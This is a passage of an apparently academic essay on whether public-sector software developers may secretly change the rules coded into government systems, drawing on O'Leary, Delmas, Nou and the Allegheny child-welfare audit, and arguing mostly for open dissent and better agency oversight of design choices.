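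Weber's demand for obedience is hardest to accept when the order is unlawful. Suppose the statute gives food assistance to anyone who left a job for a good reason, and the agency had no power to add the proof requirement. An agency head's authority comes from the law, so the agency was already acting outside its authority when the engineer changed the code, and her edit brings the tool closer to what the legislature decided.

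Supporters of this view would still tell her to refuse openly. She may have misread the statute, as programmers observed by Escher and colleagues often did without noticing. If she has read it correctly, her secret fix leaves the unlawful requirement in the specification, where the next contractor will find it and code it faithfully. An open refusal lets the agency's lawyers, and perhaps a court, examine the requirement. Refusing openly can also be part of the job. Hasluck (1968) said in *1968 Garran Oration* that a public servant does not have to please the minister, but must inform and advise him in good conscience. Companies can refuse openly too, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models.

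However, open refusal may achieve nothing. The engineer could lose her job, and her replacement could code the requirement in an afternoon. Supporters of this view have to accept that some families will then go without food assistance that a hidden edit would have given them. This is especially hard to accept when the people affected, such as children and most non-citizens, cannot vote, because the argument from overhead democracy depends on people who suffer under a rule having some way to change it.

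### What software changes

The caseworkers Lipsky described were already bending rules in the 1960s, and some hid it. Four features of software might make a developer's hidden edit worse than a caseworker's hidden rule-bending.

The engineer's edit softens the rule for every applicant. If one caseworker in an agency of a hundred with equal caseloads secretly accepted a tick instead of written proof, the rule would be softer for only about 1% of applicants. The edit does make treatment more consistent, since applicants no longer depend on which caseworker gets their file. But the caseworker has met the applicant and can judge whether the story about an abusive employer is true, whereas the engineer's code also accepts people who left because they were bored. She has made a general rule, as a legislature would, but without a legislature's chance to hear from people who disagree.

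The engineer's edit could also run for years after she leaves, whereas a caseworker's leniency usually ends when she changes jobs. Zouridis and colleagues found that rules in old systems can become almost impossible to trace. Suppose the legislature reviews the sixty-day rule three years later. The agency's figures show that the rule has turned almost nobody away, so the legislators decide it is harmless and add it to a housing programme. A different company writes that programme's software and codes the rule as written, and families who left abusive employers lose their housing support. The engineer hid the evidence that might have persuaded the legislature to repeal the rule. I find no comparable problem with an edit she had disclosed.

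The third feature is that caseworkers can no longer correct the result. When caseworkers still read each application, they would have noticed that the written proof was missing. The loss of this check counts less heavily against the engineer, because the agency removed it and she only took advantage of its absence. The check also would not have helped the applicants, since a caseworker who noticed the missing proof would have had to refuse them.

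Finally, people may have no decision-maker to appeal to. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) notes that the principles of administrative law generally concern human decisions. An applicant rejected by the software may still have a formal right of appeal, but nobody at the hearing made the decision, and if a developer hid the rule, nobody there can explain it. The families the engineer helped have no refusal to appeal, but if the agency discovers the edit, it may treat their benefits as overpayments and ask for the money back, even though they answered every question honestly.

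### A harsh developer

Suppose a neighbouring state has the opposite rule. Its specification says applicants only need to tick the box, but an engineer there thinks this invites cheating. He codes the tool to demand written proof and leaves the log blank.

By the argument from overhead democracy, both engineers are equally wrong. Each agency head now describes a policy that the software does not apply, and each engineer has made sure that nobody can correct them. Anyone who accepts the argument must apply it to both engineers, as well as to the Veterans Administration doctors and the Boston housing staff.

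Many readers will probably still think that he behaved worse, perhaps partly because of the harm. He took food assistance from families who were legally entitled to it, while she gave public money to families who were not. Supporters of the view can agree, since both engineers wronged the officials they worked for, but he also wronged the applicants. Losing the caseworker's check and a meaningful appeal also matters much more in his case, because his applicants are the ones who need those protections.

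Another reason could be that the reader agrees with her about the rule. A third case helps separate the two explanations. A developer at a tax agency thinks the penalties for filing late are unfair to wealthy investors with complicated affairs, so he secretly makes the program waive them. Like the first engineer, he is lenient and takes away nothing that anyone is entitled to. A reader who forgives her but not him is relying on a judgment about which policy is better.

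That judgment may well be correct, since a hungry family has a stronger claim than a rich investor with a late tax return. But the tax developer is just as sure of his, and nobody else can compare their judgments while the edits stay hidden. People who defend covert resistance, including some of the public servants O'Leary studied, therefore need a test that permits the first engineer's edit and rules out the other two. A developer must also be able to apply that test honestly to her own case.

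## The case for covert resistance

Defenders of covert resistance usually begin with cases where obeying would have been worse. The best-known collection of such cases is Rosemary O'Leary's *The Ethics of Dissent*, first published in 2006, though she does not defend everyone in it.

### O'Leary's guerrillas

At 28, O'Leary directed policy and planning for a US state environmental agency, where her most creative employee was secretly working with environmental groups and leaking data. Her boss shouted at her to fire him. She later became a scholar of public administration and studied public servants like him, who defy their superiors' stated or implied wishes. She called this guerrilla government. The term covers more than covert value imposition, because it includes people who leak or lobby without changing a government decision themselves.

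People who secretly disobey their bosses seldom volunteer for research. O'Leary spent a year reading how other researchers had studied hidden groups, such as crack dealers and employees who steal, and then combined interviews, surveys, published sources and her own observation. These methods produced detailed accounts of what guerrillas did and why, but they cannot show how common guerrillas are. The accounts also probably leave out people whose resistance failed or embarrassed them.

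Four of O'Leary's guerrillas were scientists, three at the US Department of the Interior and one at the Nevada Department of Wildlife. They wanted more water for Nevada's wetlands, which were drying out as farms drew on the rivers. When they could not change their agencies' policy from inside, they campaigned in secret for a new law. Their superiors testified against the bill, but Congress passed it, and Nevada's voters backed the policy in a referendum. O'Leary answers "yes and no" to whether the four acted accountably. They disregarded their agencies' view of what Congress and the state wanted, but elected representatives and voters later chose the policy the four had promoted.

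Edward Snowden, whom O'Leary added later, had a job more like a developer's. Private contractors employed him to work on computer systems for the US National Security Agency (NSA). His duties included creating accounts for senior officials, and he used those accounts to read files that were closed to him. He also captured a colleague's password when the colleague typed it into his computer. Over three months he copied an estimated 1.7 million secret documents without anyone noticing. He passed documents to journalists to expose the NSA's mass collection of phone and internet data, then identified himself in a video. He had not reported his concerns internally first. At the CIA, he had received a critical note in his personnel file after pointing out a software fault, and he had studied what happened to Thomas Drake, an NSA official who did use the official channels.

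Snowden had more access to secret documents as a contractor than as a government employee. O'Leary suspects that contractors may sometimes find guerrilla action easier in other ways too. She once served on a NASA task group whose leaders did not want to publish criticism of the agency. She and a few other members planned to have the group's contractors leak a minority report, because the contractors would be gone within a week. The leaders relented and nobody leaked anything. One abandoned plan is weak evidence, but the same reasoning would occur to a developer whose contract ends when the software goes live.

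O'Leary's list of tactics also includes stalling, letting superiors make mistakes, ghost-writing testimony for interest groups, and obeying in public while disobeying in private. The law professor Jennifer Nou compiled a similar list in a 2016 blog post, *Bureaucratic Resistance from Below*, which she offered as description rather than advice. In one of her examples, staff at the federal food stamp office who disliked President Reagan's cuts did what their jobs technically required but would not argue for the policy. Other officials built such a thorough record of evidence that their superiors would have struggled to reverse a decision in good faith.

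Most of these tactics delay a decision or try to get someone else to make a different one. Congress could have rejected the wetlands bill, and Reagan's appointees could have found more enthusiastic staff. The engineer in the food assistance example, however, changed the rule herself, and no legislature, court or manager had a chance to disagree, so she needs a stronger defence than the Nevada scientists do.

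O'Leary is ambivalent about covert resistance. Guerrillas have saved lives, she writes, and have also held up permits out of spite. Some police officers have secretly followed their own ideas of crime control, believing they were serving the public. She asks how a manager can tell a guerrilla giving an early warning from "a delusional single-issue fanatic", but offers no reliable method. She mostly wants managers to listen sooner. Of 216 current and former managers she surveyed, 213 said that dissent is essential to a healthy organisation if managers handle it properly. That supports hearing dissenters out, but it is little evidence for or against secret disobedience. She told the University of Kansas, for *How public organizations can manage dissent to avoid possible leaks, 'guerrilla government'* (2017), that the more leaders suppress professionals, the more likely those professionals are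 to defy them.

She does give would-be guerrillas some questions to ask themselves. Is the harm immediate and irreversible, or is there time for a more open strategy? Am I following the law? Do two laws conflict? Does the law leave this choice to officials? Have I tried every reasonable alternative? Would it be more ethical to be open? Am I correct? She does not explain how to weigh the answers, so two people could answer every question the same way and still disagree about what to do.

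### When obedience does the harm

*Unmasking Administrative Evil* (1998), by Guy Adams and Danny Balfour, explains why a government might need people who disobey. In the book, administrative evil means terrible harm done by people in ordinary professional roles who may not realise they are doing anything wrong. The main example is the Holocaust, which depended on civil servants who drafted definitions, kept records and scheduled trains. Adams and Balfour blame a technical way of thinking, in which professionals ask whether a procedure works efficiently and stop asking what it is for. In the worst cases, which they call moral inversion, an organisation persuades its staff that the harm is good.

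Software development seems vulnerable to this because developers usually work on small pieces of a system. A developer might receive the task "remove the exception for code 14" and complete it without learning that code 14 marks people whom a judge has protected from deportation.

Adams and Balfour give developers a good reason to find out what their work does, and to refuse if it is terrible. Secret edits are harder to justify on the same grounds. If professionals can do great harm without noticing it, so can a developer who resists. The harsh engineer in the neighbouring state, who secretly added a requirement for written proof, was sure he was preventing fraud. An open refusal at least lets people who disagree with the developer see the reasons for it.

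Sometimes, though, an open refusal would not help the people at risk. In 1940 Chiune Sugihara, a Japanese diplomat in Lithuania, issued visas to Jewish refugees against his government's instructions. O'Leary puts the number at about 10,000, though other estimates are lower. If Sugihara had openly refused to apply the visa rules, his ministry could have replaced him, leaving the refugees without visas.

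Obedience is also hard to defend when elected leaders are attacking democracy. Bauer (2024), in *Administrative responses to democratic backsliding*, describes how officials are trained to carry out their elected superiors' choices neutrally but given little guidance for when doing so would make them accomplices. Weber's ethic of office does not help much, because it requires officials to object and then obey. Some scholars have turned instead to the philosopher Hegel, who thought civil servants had an ethical role in the state beyond following orders. Bauer also looks in public administration theory for grounds that could justify resistance.

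The argument from overhead democracy is that a developer should obey a bad rule because voters can remove the people responsible for it. But suppose a minister orders a developer to make the voter registration software drop people in districts that support the opposition. If the developer obeys, voters lose the power that was supposed to make obedience acceptable. Someone who believes in overhead democracy could therefore support resistance in this case.

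But few orders are this clear. Partisans often describe their opponents' ordinary policies as threats to democracy, and a developer who hates the government will easily believe them. The engineer's sixty-day rule is harsh, but it does not stop anyone from voting against the people who made it.

### Whether resistance has to be open

Nou returned to the subject in *Civil Servant Disobedience* (2019), which the law professor Michael Herz summarised for Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. She thinks it is extremely hard to justify career staff openly and sincerely defying the political appointees above them. Her first condition for justifying it is that "reciprocal hierarchy" has broken down. In a healthy agency, superiors have the final say but pay attention to the information and expertise that staff pass up to them. When superiors block that flow, disobedience can help repair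 how the agency makes decisions.

Staff must also have tried every internal route that is not futile, follow their profession's norms, stick to matters they understand, and accept the legal consequences. Their superiors must clearly have violated an important value, such as legality or scientific integrity. Herz objects that Nou considers how clear the violation is but not how serious, and suggests that the disobedience should also be proportionate to its justification. Meeting all these conditions would still not justify the engineer's edit, because Nou defends only open defiance.

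The emphasis on openness comes from the theory of civil disobedience, especially the work of the philosopher John Rawls. He defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. The people who do it accept punishment, which shows that they are sincere and still respect the legal system as a whole. Rawls saw civil disobedience as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice, which a secret act cannot make because the majority does not know about it.

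The philosopher Candice Delmas disagrees that principled lawbreaking must be public. She calls lawbreaking that is covert, or that breaks Rawls's other rules, "uncivil disobedience", and argues that it can sometimes serve the same values as civil disobedience. In one of her examples, anonymous activists broke into an FBI office, stole more than a thousand documents and sent them to reporters. The documents exposed an unconstitutional programme, which the FBI then ended.

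Delmas also points out that some lawbreakers are not trying to send a message. A doctor who performs abortions where they are illegal wants to help her patients, and publicity would stop her. The same could be true of Sugihara, and of a developer whose edit protects people only while it stays secret. This is probably the best argument for a hidden edit. But Delmas recognises no general right to uncivil disobedience, and thinks each kind needs its own defence.

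In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) defends one kind of secret act, the taking and leaking of classified information, under certain conditions. She argues that in a democracy such leaks, which she calls "political vigilantism", are wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, because citizens have a duty to respect the way their society has divided power, including the power to keep secrets. In her view, a leak can be justified if the government is hiding serious wrongdoing or a policy that the public ought to debate. The leaker should normally try lawful routes first, unless they would be useless, and should take care to limit the harm, for example by removing the names of undercover agents.

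Only part of this argument applies to a developer. Delmas argues that leaks can be valuable because they inform people about what their government is doing. A leak is public even if the leaker is anonymous. The engineer's edit instead leaves the public and the agency head with a false belief about who gets food assistance. She could defend it as a way of rescuing families, but not as a contribution to public debate.

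### Six conditions and two hidden edits

None of these writers gives rules for secret changes to software, but their arguments suggest six conditions that a defender could accept. The change should prevent a grave wrong. The rule or order it resists should clearly break the law or violate someone's rights, so that the developer is not relying only on their own view of good policy. The developer should have tried objecting openly, or have good reason to think it would be useless. The change should do no more than is needed. The agency should be able to reverse it without lasting damage if the developer turns out to be wrong. The developer should keep a record and admit to the change once secrecy no longer protects anyone. This last condition is weaker than what Rawls and Nou require, because it lets the developer delay disclosure.

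In a second invented case, a developer employed by a federal immigration agency maintains the software that flags people for deportation. Officers usually act on a flag within two days. The software skips anyone with a court order blocking their removal, and a manager tells the developer to delete this check. He reports that he has done so but secretly leaves it running under another name. The law may entitle him to refuse the order, but it does not authorise him to mislead the agency about what its software does.

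| Condition | He keeps the court-order check | She accepts a tick instead of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Grave wrong | Yes: some people could be deported into danger | Arguably: some families would go without food assistance |
| Clear illegality or rights violation | Yes, while the court orders are in force | No: the rule is harsh, but she has no evidence that it is unlawful |
| Last resort | Only if no court or lawyer can act in time | No: she raised it with nobody |
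| Proportion | Yes: the check affects only people with court orders | No: the tick also admits people who left for trivial reasons |
| Reversibility | Yes: the agency can still deport someone later | Partly: the agency can restore the rule, but families may have to repay benefits |
| Answering for it | Yes, if he keeps a record and discloses it | No: she left the log blank and has no plan to tell anyone |

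He has a reasonable defence, but perhaps only for a few days. The judges who issued the orders and the lawyers of the people concerned would want to know that the agency was about to ignore those orders, and he could tell them while the hidden check holds the flags back. Once a court has stepped in, he no longer needs secrecy. If he keeps the check hidden for a year without telling a court, he is running his own deportation policy, even if that policy is lawful.

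The engineer fails most of the conditions. If the proof requirement were unlawful, she would have a much better case on legality, but she still would not have asked anyone about the rule.

The six conditions also rule out the harsh engineer and the tax developer who waived penalties for rich investors, since neither was preventing a clear violation of anyone's rights. Readers who want a test that permits the first engineer's edit but forbids the other two could drop the legality condition and ask only how badly people need help. That test would rightly favour hungry families over rich investors. But the harsh engineer could reply that fraud takes money from families in greater need, and the result would then depend on who was right about fraud. The legality condition is useful because people who disagree about policy can often agree that a court order is in force.

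### From one file to every file

Sugihara could consider each visa application separately, but a hidden edit to an algorithm applies to everyone the algorithm assesses. The conditions for justified resistance are harder to meet for a rule than for a single case.

Suppose the immigration agency's software would flag 2,000 people a month without the hidden check, and its records show court orders against removing 100 of them. Ten of those orders have expired, but nobody has updated the records. A caseworker who was quietly protecting one person could phone the court and find out. The check protects all 100, so each month it also blocks ten removals that no court has forbidden. That may be acceptable for the sake of protecting the other 90, but the developer can't weigh the ten unless he knows about them.

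Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to find. Developers normally ask a colleague to review their code, and the colleague might know that the court records are out of date. A developer who is hiding an edit does without this help. Most of the teams that Escher and colleagues observed missed serious faults in their legal tools, even though they worked openly and had partners to talk to. A developer working alone and in secret has less reason to be confident of his answer to O'Leary's last question.

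A hidden rule can also outlast the reason for it, because the code keeps running. If the agency withdraws its unlawful order or Congress changes the law, the rule will still apply the developer's old judgment. A careful resister would give the rule an expiry date, but it might then expire while people still need protection.

The developer also involves colleagues who have not agreed to resist, whereas a caseworker who bends a rule tells any lies herself. After the developer in the deportation case falsely reports that the check is gone, the agency's lawyers may repeat this to a judge, and officers may sign documents that rely on it. They could face serious consequences for statements they believed to be true.

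Development teams usually keep every earlier version of their code, so a developer who preserves that history and logs the affected cases can later show exactly what he changed and for whom. The Boston housing staff, who lost some applicants' files, left no record as useful. Such records make it easier for a developer to meet the conditions on reversibility and answering for the edit, but only if he plans for them from the start.

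### How well the open channels work

The last-resort condition depends on whether a developer could have stopped the wrong openly. On paper, a US federal employee has several ways to do this. Brookings' *When told to break the law must feds just follow orders* explains that agencies may not fire, demote or otherwise punish employees for refusing an order that would violate a law, rule or regulation. The deportation developer could therefore refuse to delete the check. A 1912 act guarantees federal employees the right to give information to Congress. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects many who reveal fraud and other wrongdoing, though Delmas notes that it does not cover NSA, FBI and CIA staff. More than 70 agencies also have inspectors general, who investigate fraud and abuse from inside the government.

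Employees have occasionally sued their own agencies. Immigration agents did so under President Obama, arguing that his directives on undocumented immigrants required them to break federal law. The courts dismissed the case on procedural grounds. *Civil Servant Suits*, a law review article, describes the right to resist unlawful orders as rarely exercised and little understood, and argues that such lawsuits could help keep the executive within the law. *Guerrilla Statesmanship* describes how the Supreme Court has narrowed free speech protection for public employees who dissent. Since a 2006 decision, the First Amendment has not protected what they say as part of their official duties.

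A separate law, 41 U.S.C. § 4712, forbids companies working under federal contracts or grants from punishing employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including gross waste of federal money, violations of law related to the contract, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Employees can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the federal officials who oversee the contract, or a company manager responsible for dealing with misconduct. If the company retaliates, the employee can complain to the agency's inspector general and later go to court. Intelligence work is again an exception.

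Food assistance relies heavily on federal money, so this law might protect the engineer, although a lawyer would have to check how it applies to a state's contractor. It would protect her if she reasonably believed the proof requirement was illegal. It would do little for her if she only thought the requirement was cruel, because whistleblower laws generally protect people who report wrongdoing, and a harsh but lawful policy does not count.

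Professional codes leave more room for disobedience than for concealment. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computing professionals, tells its members to challenge unethical rules, to consider using existing channels before breaking one, and to accept responsibility if they do break it. It also tells them to be honest about what their systems do. The American Society for Public Administration tells its members to give officials full and accurate information. Both codes leave some room for the deportation developer to refuse his order, but neither excuses the engineer's blank log. Neither code can protect a member's job.

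Many people who use the official channels do suffer for it, or believe they do. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, surveyed federal workers in 1992 and 2010. Each time, about a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and thought they had been identified said they had experienced reprisals or threats. These figures are old and rely on employees' own perceptions, and the results might differ for developers who work for contractors. Still, a developer with a family and a mortgage would be right to take a risk of that size seriously.

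Drake's experience explains why Snowden thought the official route was hopeless. Drake complained about the NSA's domestic surveillance to his superiors, two inspectors general and the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress, but the surveillance continued. Years later he gave unclassified material to a newspaper. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, then dropped those charges just before trial, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. By then he had lost his job and savings.

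The official route worked better in Brazil. The Ideas Letter's *Bureaucracy Reconsidered* describes a health ministry official who filed a formal complaint in 2021 about pressure from President Bolsonaro's appointees to approve overpriced vaccines. The government criticised and intimidated him, but his complaint led to a major investigation that uncovered a corruption scheme. Writers tend to pick dramatic examples like these, so we cannot tell from them how often complaints succeed.

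Drake's complaints neither stopped the surveillance nor protected him. The Brazilian official's complaint did stop the wrong, although he suffered for it. Only a complaint's failure to stop the wrong clearly helps to justify a hidden edit. If an open complaint would work but get the developer fired, she may have an understandable excuse for keeping quiet, but she cannot say that secrecy was the only way to help the people affected.

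US federal employees have had less reason to trust the official channels since 2025. In January of that year President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. He also ordered a new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, for career staff whose work influences policy. Agencies can dismiss these staff more easily, and the staff cannot appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. For much of 2025 the board had too few members to decide appeals. In February 2026 the government's personnel office finalised the rules for the new category, which it expected to cover about 50,000 posts.

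Most developers probably don't hold such posts, but some of the senior officials who would have to act on their complaints do. The deportation developer could now argue more convincingly that an internal complaint would be useless. He would still have to explain why he did not contact the courts, whose judges the president cannot dismiss.

The engineer's position is different because she had a much easier option than a formal complaint. She could have written one line in the project log, saying that the proof requirement would shut out people who had fled abusive employers and asking whether the agency wanted that. Perhaps she doubted that anyone would read it. If she was right, the agency had asked developers to report their departures from the specification without assigning anyone to respond.

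## The case that the fault is missing process

Some scholars think that hunting for disloyal developers misreads the problem. If nobody at the agency was ever going to read the engineer's log, dismissing her would leave the next developer in the same position. An agency that buys a system without discussing its design choices leaves those choices to the vendor. The vendor's staff may choose in good faith and hide nothing, but the result is still a policy that no accountable official has considered.

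### How an agency buys a policy

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) make this argument at length in *Procurement as Policy*, starting from a criminal case in Wisconsin. The defendant, Loomis, objected to the state's use of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, in sentencing him. He lost in the state's highest court and asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. The federal government's lawyer conceded that the use of gender in such scores raised a serious constitutional question, but advised the Court to decline because it was unclear how COMPAS used gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had ever discussed the use of gender, and they conclude that the state left the matter to the vendor.

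They describe five kinds of design choice that make policy, beginning with what a system should optimise. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery stores that served mainly Muslim East African communities from accepting food stamps. Its fraud-detection system had flagged large purchases made minutes apart and payments in whole dollars. A reporter found innocent explanations for both patterns. Women often shopped together and made few trips because they lacked transport, and customers ordered halal meat by the dollar, sometimes buying a whole goat. The system used one model, on the assumption that fraud looks the same in every community. Choosing one model over several for different groups was a policy decision, and because of it these families lost the shops that met their religious needs.

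Developers also choose the outcome a model predicts, the kind of model and the data it learns from. Tools meant to predict reoffending usually predict arrest, although police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour. PredPol's developers used mathematics from the study of earthquakes to tell police where to patrol, and so assumed that one crime sets off others nearby, as a tremor sets off aftershocks.

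The fifth choice is how staff use the output. Amazon sold police a face-matching service with a default confidence threshold of 80%, while its documentation recommended 99% for many police uses. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested the service at the default setting, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people who had been arrested. A police department that kept the default would have adopted Amazon's view of how many false matches to accept.

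Purchasing rules do little to alert officials to such choices, because they exist to secure a good price and fair competition. Usually, only a losing bidder can challenge the purchase. The federal Administrative Procedure Act normally makes agencies publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but it exempts contracts and internal management. Staff often lack the skill to question a vendor, and the vendor may keep the code secret. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could supply both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve.

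### The duties that go unmet

Federal courts can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, they look for a record showing that the agency examined the relevant evidence and explained its choice. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to meet this standard when a design choice limits what staff can decide later, or settles a question of values that neither the statute nor science answers.

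Their precedents involve formulas on paper. In 1974 a federal appeals court considered a parole board's table, which converted the severity of an offence and a score for the prisoner into a range of months in prison. The board called its guidelines mere statements of policy. The court held that the public should have had a chance to participate, because the calculation was mechanical and had serious consequences. In another case, a department's regulation required "appropriate" fences around dangerous animals, and an internal memo set the height at eight feet. The court rejected the number because the department had adopted it with so little process. In a third case, a court sent a mine-safety decision back because the agency had considered how often carbon monoxide monitors would miss a danger but not how often they would raise false alarms. Anyone who sets a decision threshold has to trade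 off the same two kinds of error.

By this standard, an agency that bought a model and never asked about its threshold would have no reasons to show a court. The argument is persuasive, but it extends these cases to software and is not drawn from court rulings on software. The cases also concern federal agencies, while the state agency in the food assistance example would answer mainly to state law.

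Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to justify what a system optimises, how its makers chose and treated the data, what the model assumes, and how staff work with its output. They recommend that agencies publish impact assessments explaining the policy choices before committing themselves. They also favour "contestable" design, which lets staff see and change the settings that involve values. HunchLab, a policing product, let each community decide how much more important it was to prevent a murder than a burglary.

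All this takes expertise that few agencies have. Mulligan and Bamberger hoped to share it through two federal technology teams, the US Digital Service and 18F. The Trump administration renamed the Digital Service the US DOGE Service in January 2025 and closed 18F that March, so neither is available in the form they had in mind.

### Due process and missing options

Mulligan and Bamberger build on the law professor Danielle Citron, whose *Technological Due Process* (2008) dealt with earlier software that applied rules written by programmers. Citron worried that programmers distort policy when they translate it into code, partly because they prefer questions with yes-or-no answers. The law student who told Escher and colleagues that vaguer wording could not be coded had the same difficulty. Citron concluded that agencies should not automate decisions that call for judgment about individual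 circumstances. Where they do automate, she wanted each system to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind every decision, and hearing officers to explain in detail how they had relied on the system.

Machine learning makes her audit trail harder to provide. A model trained on caseworkers' past decisions learns to predict what they decided but not why, so there may be no rule to record. People may also be unable to see the result, which keeps them from arguing that it is wrong. Families in Allegheny County and their lawyers, for example, are not allowed to know the scores that a child-welfare model gives the families, according to a report published by the Pulitzer Center.

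Software can also take away a choice that the law allows. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes a program that the US Social Security Administration requires its disability examiners to use. The program leads them through a fixed series of screens and produces the explanation that judges later read. The agency once reconfigured it, without amending the regulation, so that examiners could not inadvertently base a decision on one particular rule. Talbert compares this with a change that stopped the US immigration service's detention tool from recommending release. If a program rules out a line of reasoning, the file contains no trace of it, so a judge has no reason to ask why the examiner did not consider it.

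Talbert, a data scientist, argues that such a change may amount to making a rule, which would require public notice and comment. He limits the claim to systems that meet three conditions: staff must use them for decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests, they restrict reasoning that the law permits across many cases, and they shape the official record. These limits would leave agencies free to make most small changes.

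The harsh engineer in the neighbouring state, who secretly replaced a tick box with a demand for written proof, may have done what Talbert describes. If caseworkers there had to rely on the tool, a judge would see that an applicant had supplied no proof but would not know that the agency's rule did not require any. But a duty to publish such changes applies to the agency, which cannot publish a change it does not know about.

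### The Allegheny audit

Allegheny County, which answered Brauneis and Goodman's request so well, provides the best-documented example of design choices acting as policy. Since August 2016, the county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when someone calls its hotline to report possible child neglect. The tool uses county records to estimate the probability that a court will remove a child from home within two years, and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. Call screeners use the score to help decide whether to investigate. State law requires an investigation of any alleged abuse or severe neglect, so the tool doesn't affect whether those cases are investigated.

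The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* reports a 2023 audit of the tool by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues. At their request, the county gave them anonymised records of calls from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables, and the weights of the model it was using in July 2021. They measured how particular choices affected different families, then retrained the model without some of the data to see what changed.

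One choice was to give each household a single result based on its highest-scoring child. In the audit's hypothetical example, a call concerns a five-year-old who scores 5 and has siblings aged 10 and 15 who score 10 and 18. The screener sees the household labeled "high-risk" because someone in it scores at least 18 and a child is under 16. The household is then investigated by default unless a supervisor overrides this. The developers had mostly reported the tool's accuracy for individual children, although screeners never saw individual scores.

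The developers also gave the model as much information as they could, including records of juvenile probation and mental health treatment. Some of it marked families permanently, such as whether anyone in the household had ever been in the county jail. The audit counted a household as Black if the records listed at least one member as Black.

| What the design picks out | Black households | Other households |
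|---|---|---|
| "High-risk" label under the household policy | 33% | 20% |
| Someone has ever been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Someone has ever been on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Someone has ever been eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

Larger households are more likely to include someone with a record, but Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size.

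The developers might have defended these variables as necessary for accuracy. They measured accuracy as the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was later removed than to one who was not. Guessing would get 0.5, and the full model got 0.739. It got 0.737 without the juvenile probation data, and also 0.737 without any of the permanent markers. The versions were about equally accurate, a case of model multiplicity, so the developers could not choose among them on accuracy alone. An official who still wanted the probation data would have to give another reason for it.

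For calls involving at least five people, removing the permanent markers would have narrowed the racial gap in recommended investigations only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. The ACLU audit examined the tool's recommendations rather than what screeners did with them, and the county had moved to a newer version of the tool by the time the audit was published. Gerchick and colleagues believed several of the same choices still shaped the newer version.

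They asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published. In April 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), which was still using the tool, defended it in a review of research. The review's strongest evidence came from *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023), which compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Among the highest-risk calls, the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, which is a reason for some caution about the result but not for dismissing it.

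The two findings are compatible, because screeners may treat families more equally with the tool than without it even if another version of the tool might have done better. Some of the improvement may be due to the screeners rather than the tool. An independent study by Cheng and colleagues found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% racial disparity in investigations, which the staff reduced to 9%.

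Everything the audit found can be explained without bad faith. The developers published reports on how they built the tool, and in a footnote they called one threshold for choosing variables "rather arbitrary". The county handed over its data and weights. Its policy of assessing every child in a household was older than the tool. Concealment is one of the four tests for covert value imposition, and there is no sign of it here.

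### When the county did have a process

Allegheny County already had a lot of process, which makes it an awkward example for anyone who thinks more would solve the problem. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, list competitive procurement, an outside ethics review and two evaluations. By its own account, the county also held six meetings about the project, three of them early on to collect feedback from "key external stakeholders". Pandey and Saxena closely read official and community documents about the county's tool and about police surveillance in Detroit and Oakland. Some affected families objected that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children. None of the county documents they studied recorded this as an objection officials had considered, even to reject it. The "community" the county consulted was largely its own staff, service providers, advocacy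 groups and foundations.

Although a study of documents cannot show what officials discussed privately, it does show how a review can look thorough and still omit the main question. The ethics reviewers thought it hard to object to using the most accurate instrument available. The audit later found several versions with almost the same accuracy, so the reviewers' principle gave little basis for choosing between them.

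Oakland gave its process more force by requiring the city council to consider a privacy commission's recommendation before approving surveillance technology. But the commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the city of withholding documents the commissioners had requested. A legal duty to consult is more effective than a promise to listen, but someone must have the time and power to enforce it.

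### A policy that changes with the budget

An agency can also change who gets help without changing the code. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of allocating a scarce service. A hierarchical system helps everyone in the neediest category before anyone in the next, while a weighted system gives each category a fixed share of the places. Moon and Guha assume that everyone within a category has the same chance of getting help, so any disparity between social groups comes from the system's structure, not from prejudice within a category.

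Suppose 100 people need housing, 40 of them in a high-need category and 60 in a lower one. Group A has 30 people in the high category and 20 in the lower, and group B has 10 and 40. The weighted system gives half the places to each category.

| Places available | Hierarchical: A housed | Hierarchical: B housed | Weighted: A housed | Weighted: B housed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 80% | 60% | 76% | 64% |
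| 40 | 60% | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| 20 | 30% | 10% | 22% | 18% |

The hierarchical system houses members of group A at 1.33 times the rate of group B when there are 70 places, and at three times the rate when there are 20. The difference is 20 percentage points in both cases, so an official who looked only at percentage points would think the cut in places had not affected fairness. Moon and Guha prove that under hierarchical prioritisation the relative disparity can grow without limit as resources become scarcer. The weighted system keeps the ratio steady in this example, but with 40 places it houses only 20 of the 40 people in greatest need, while the hierarchical system houses all 40.

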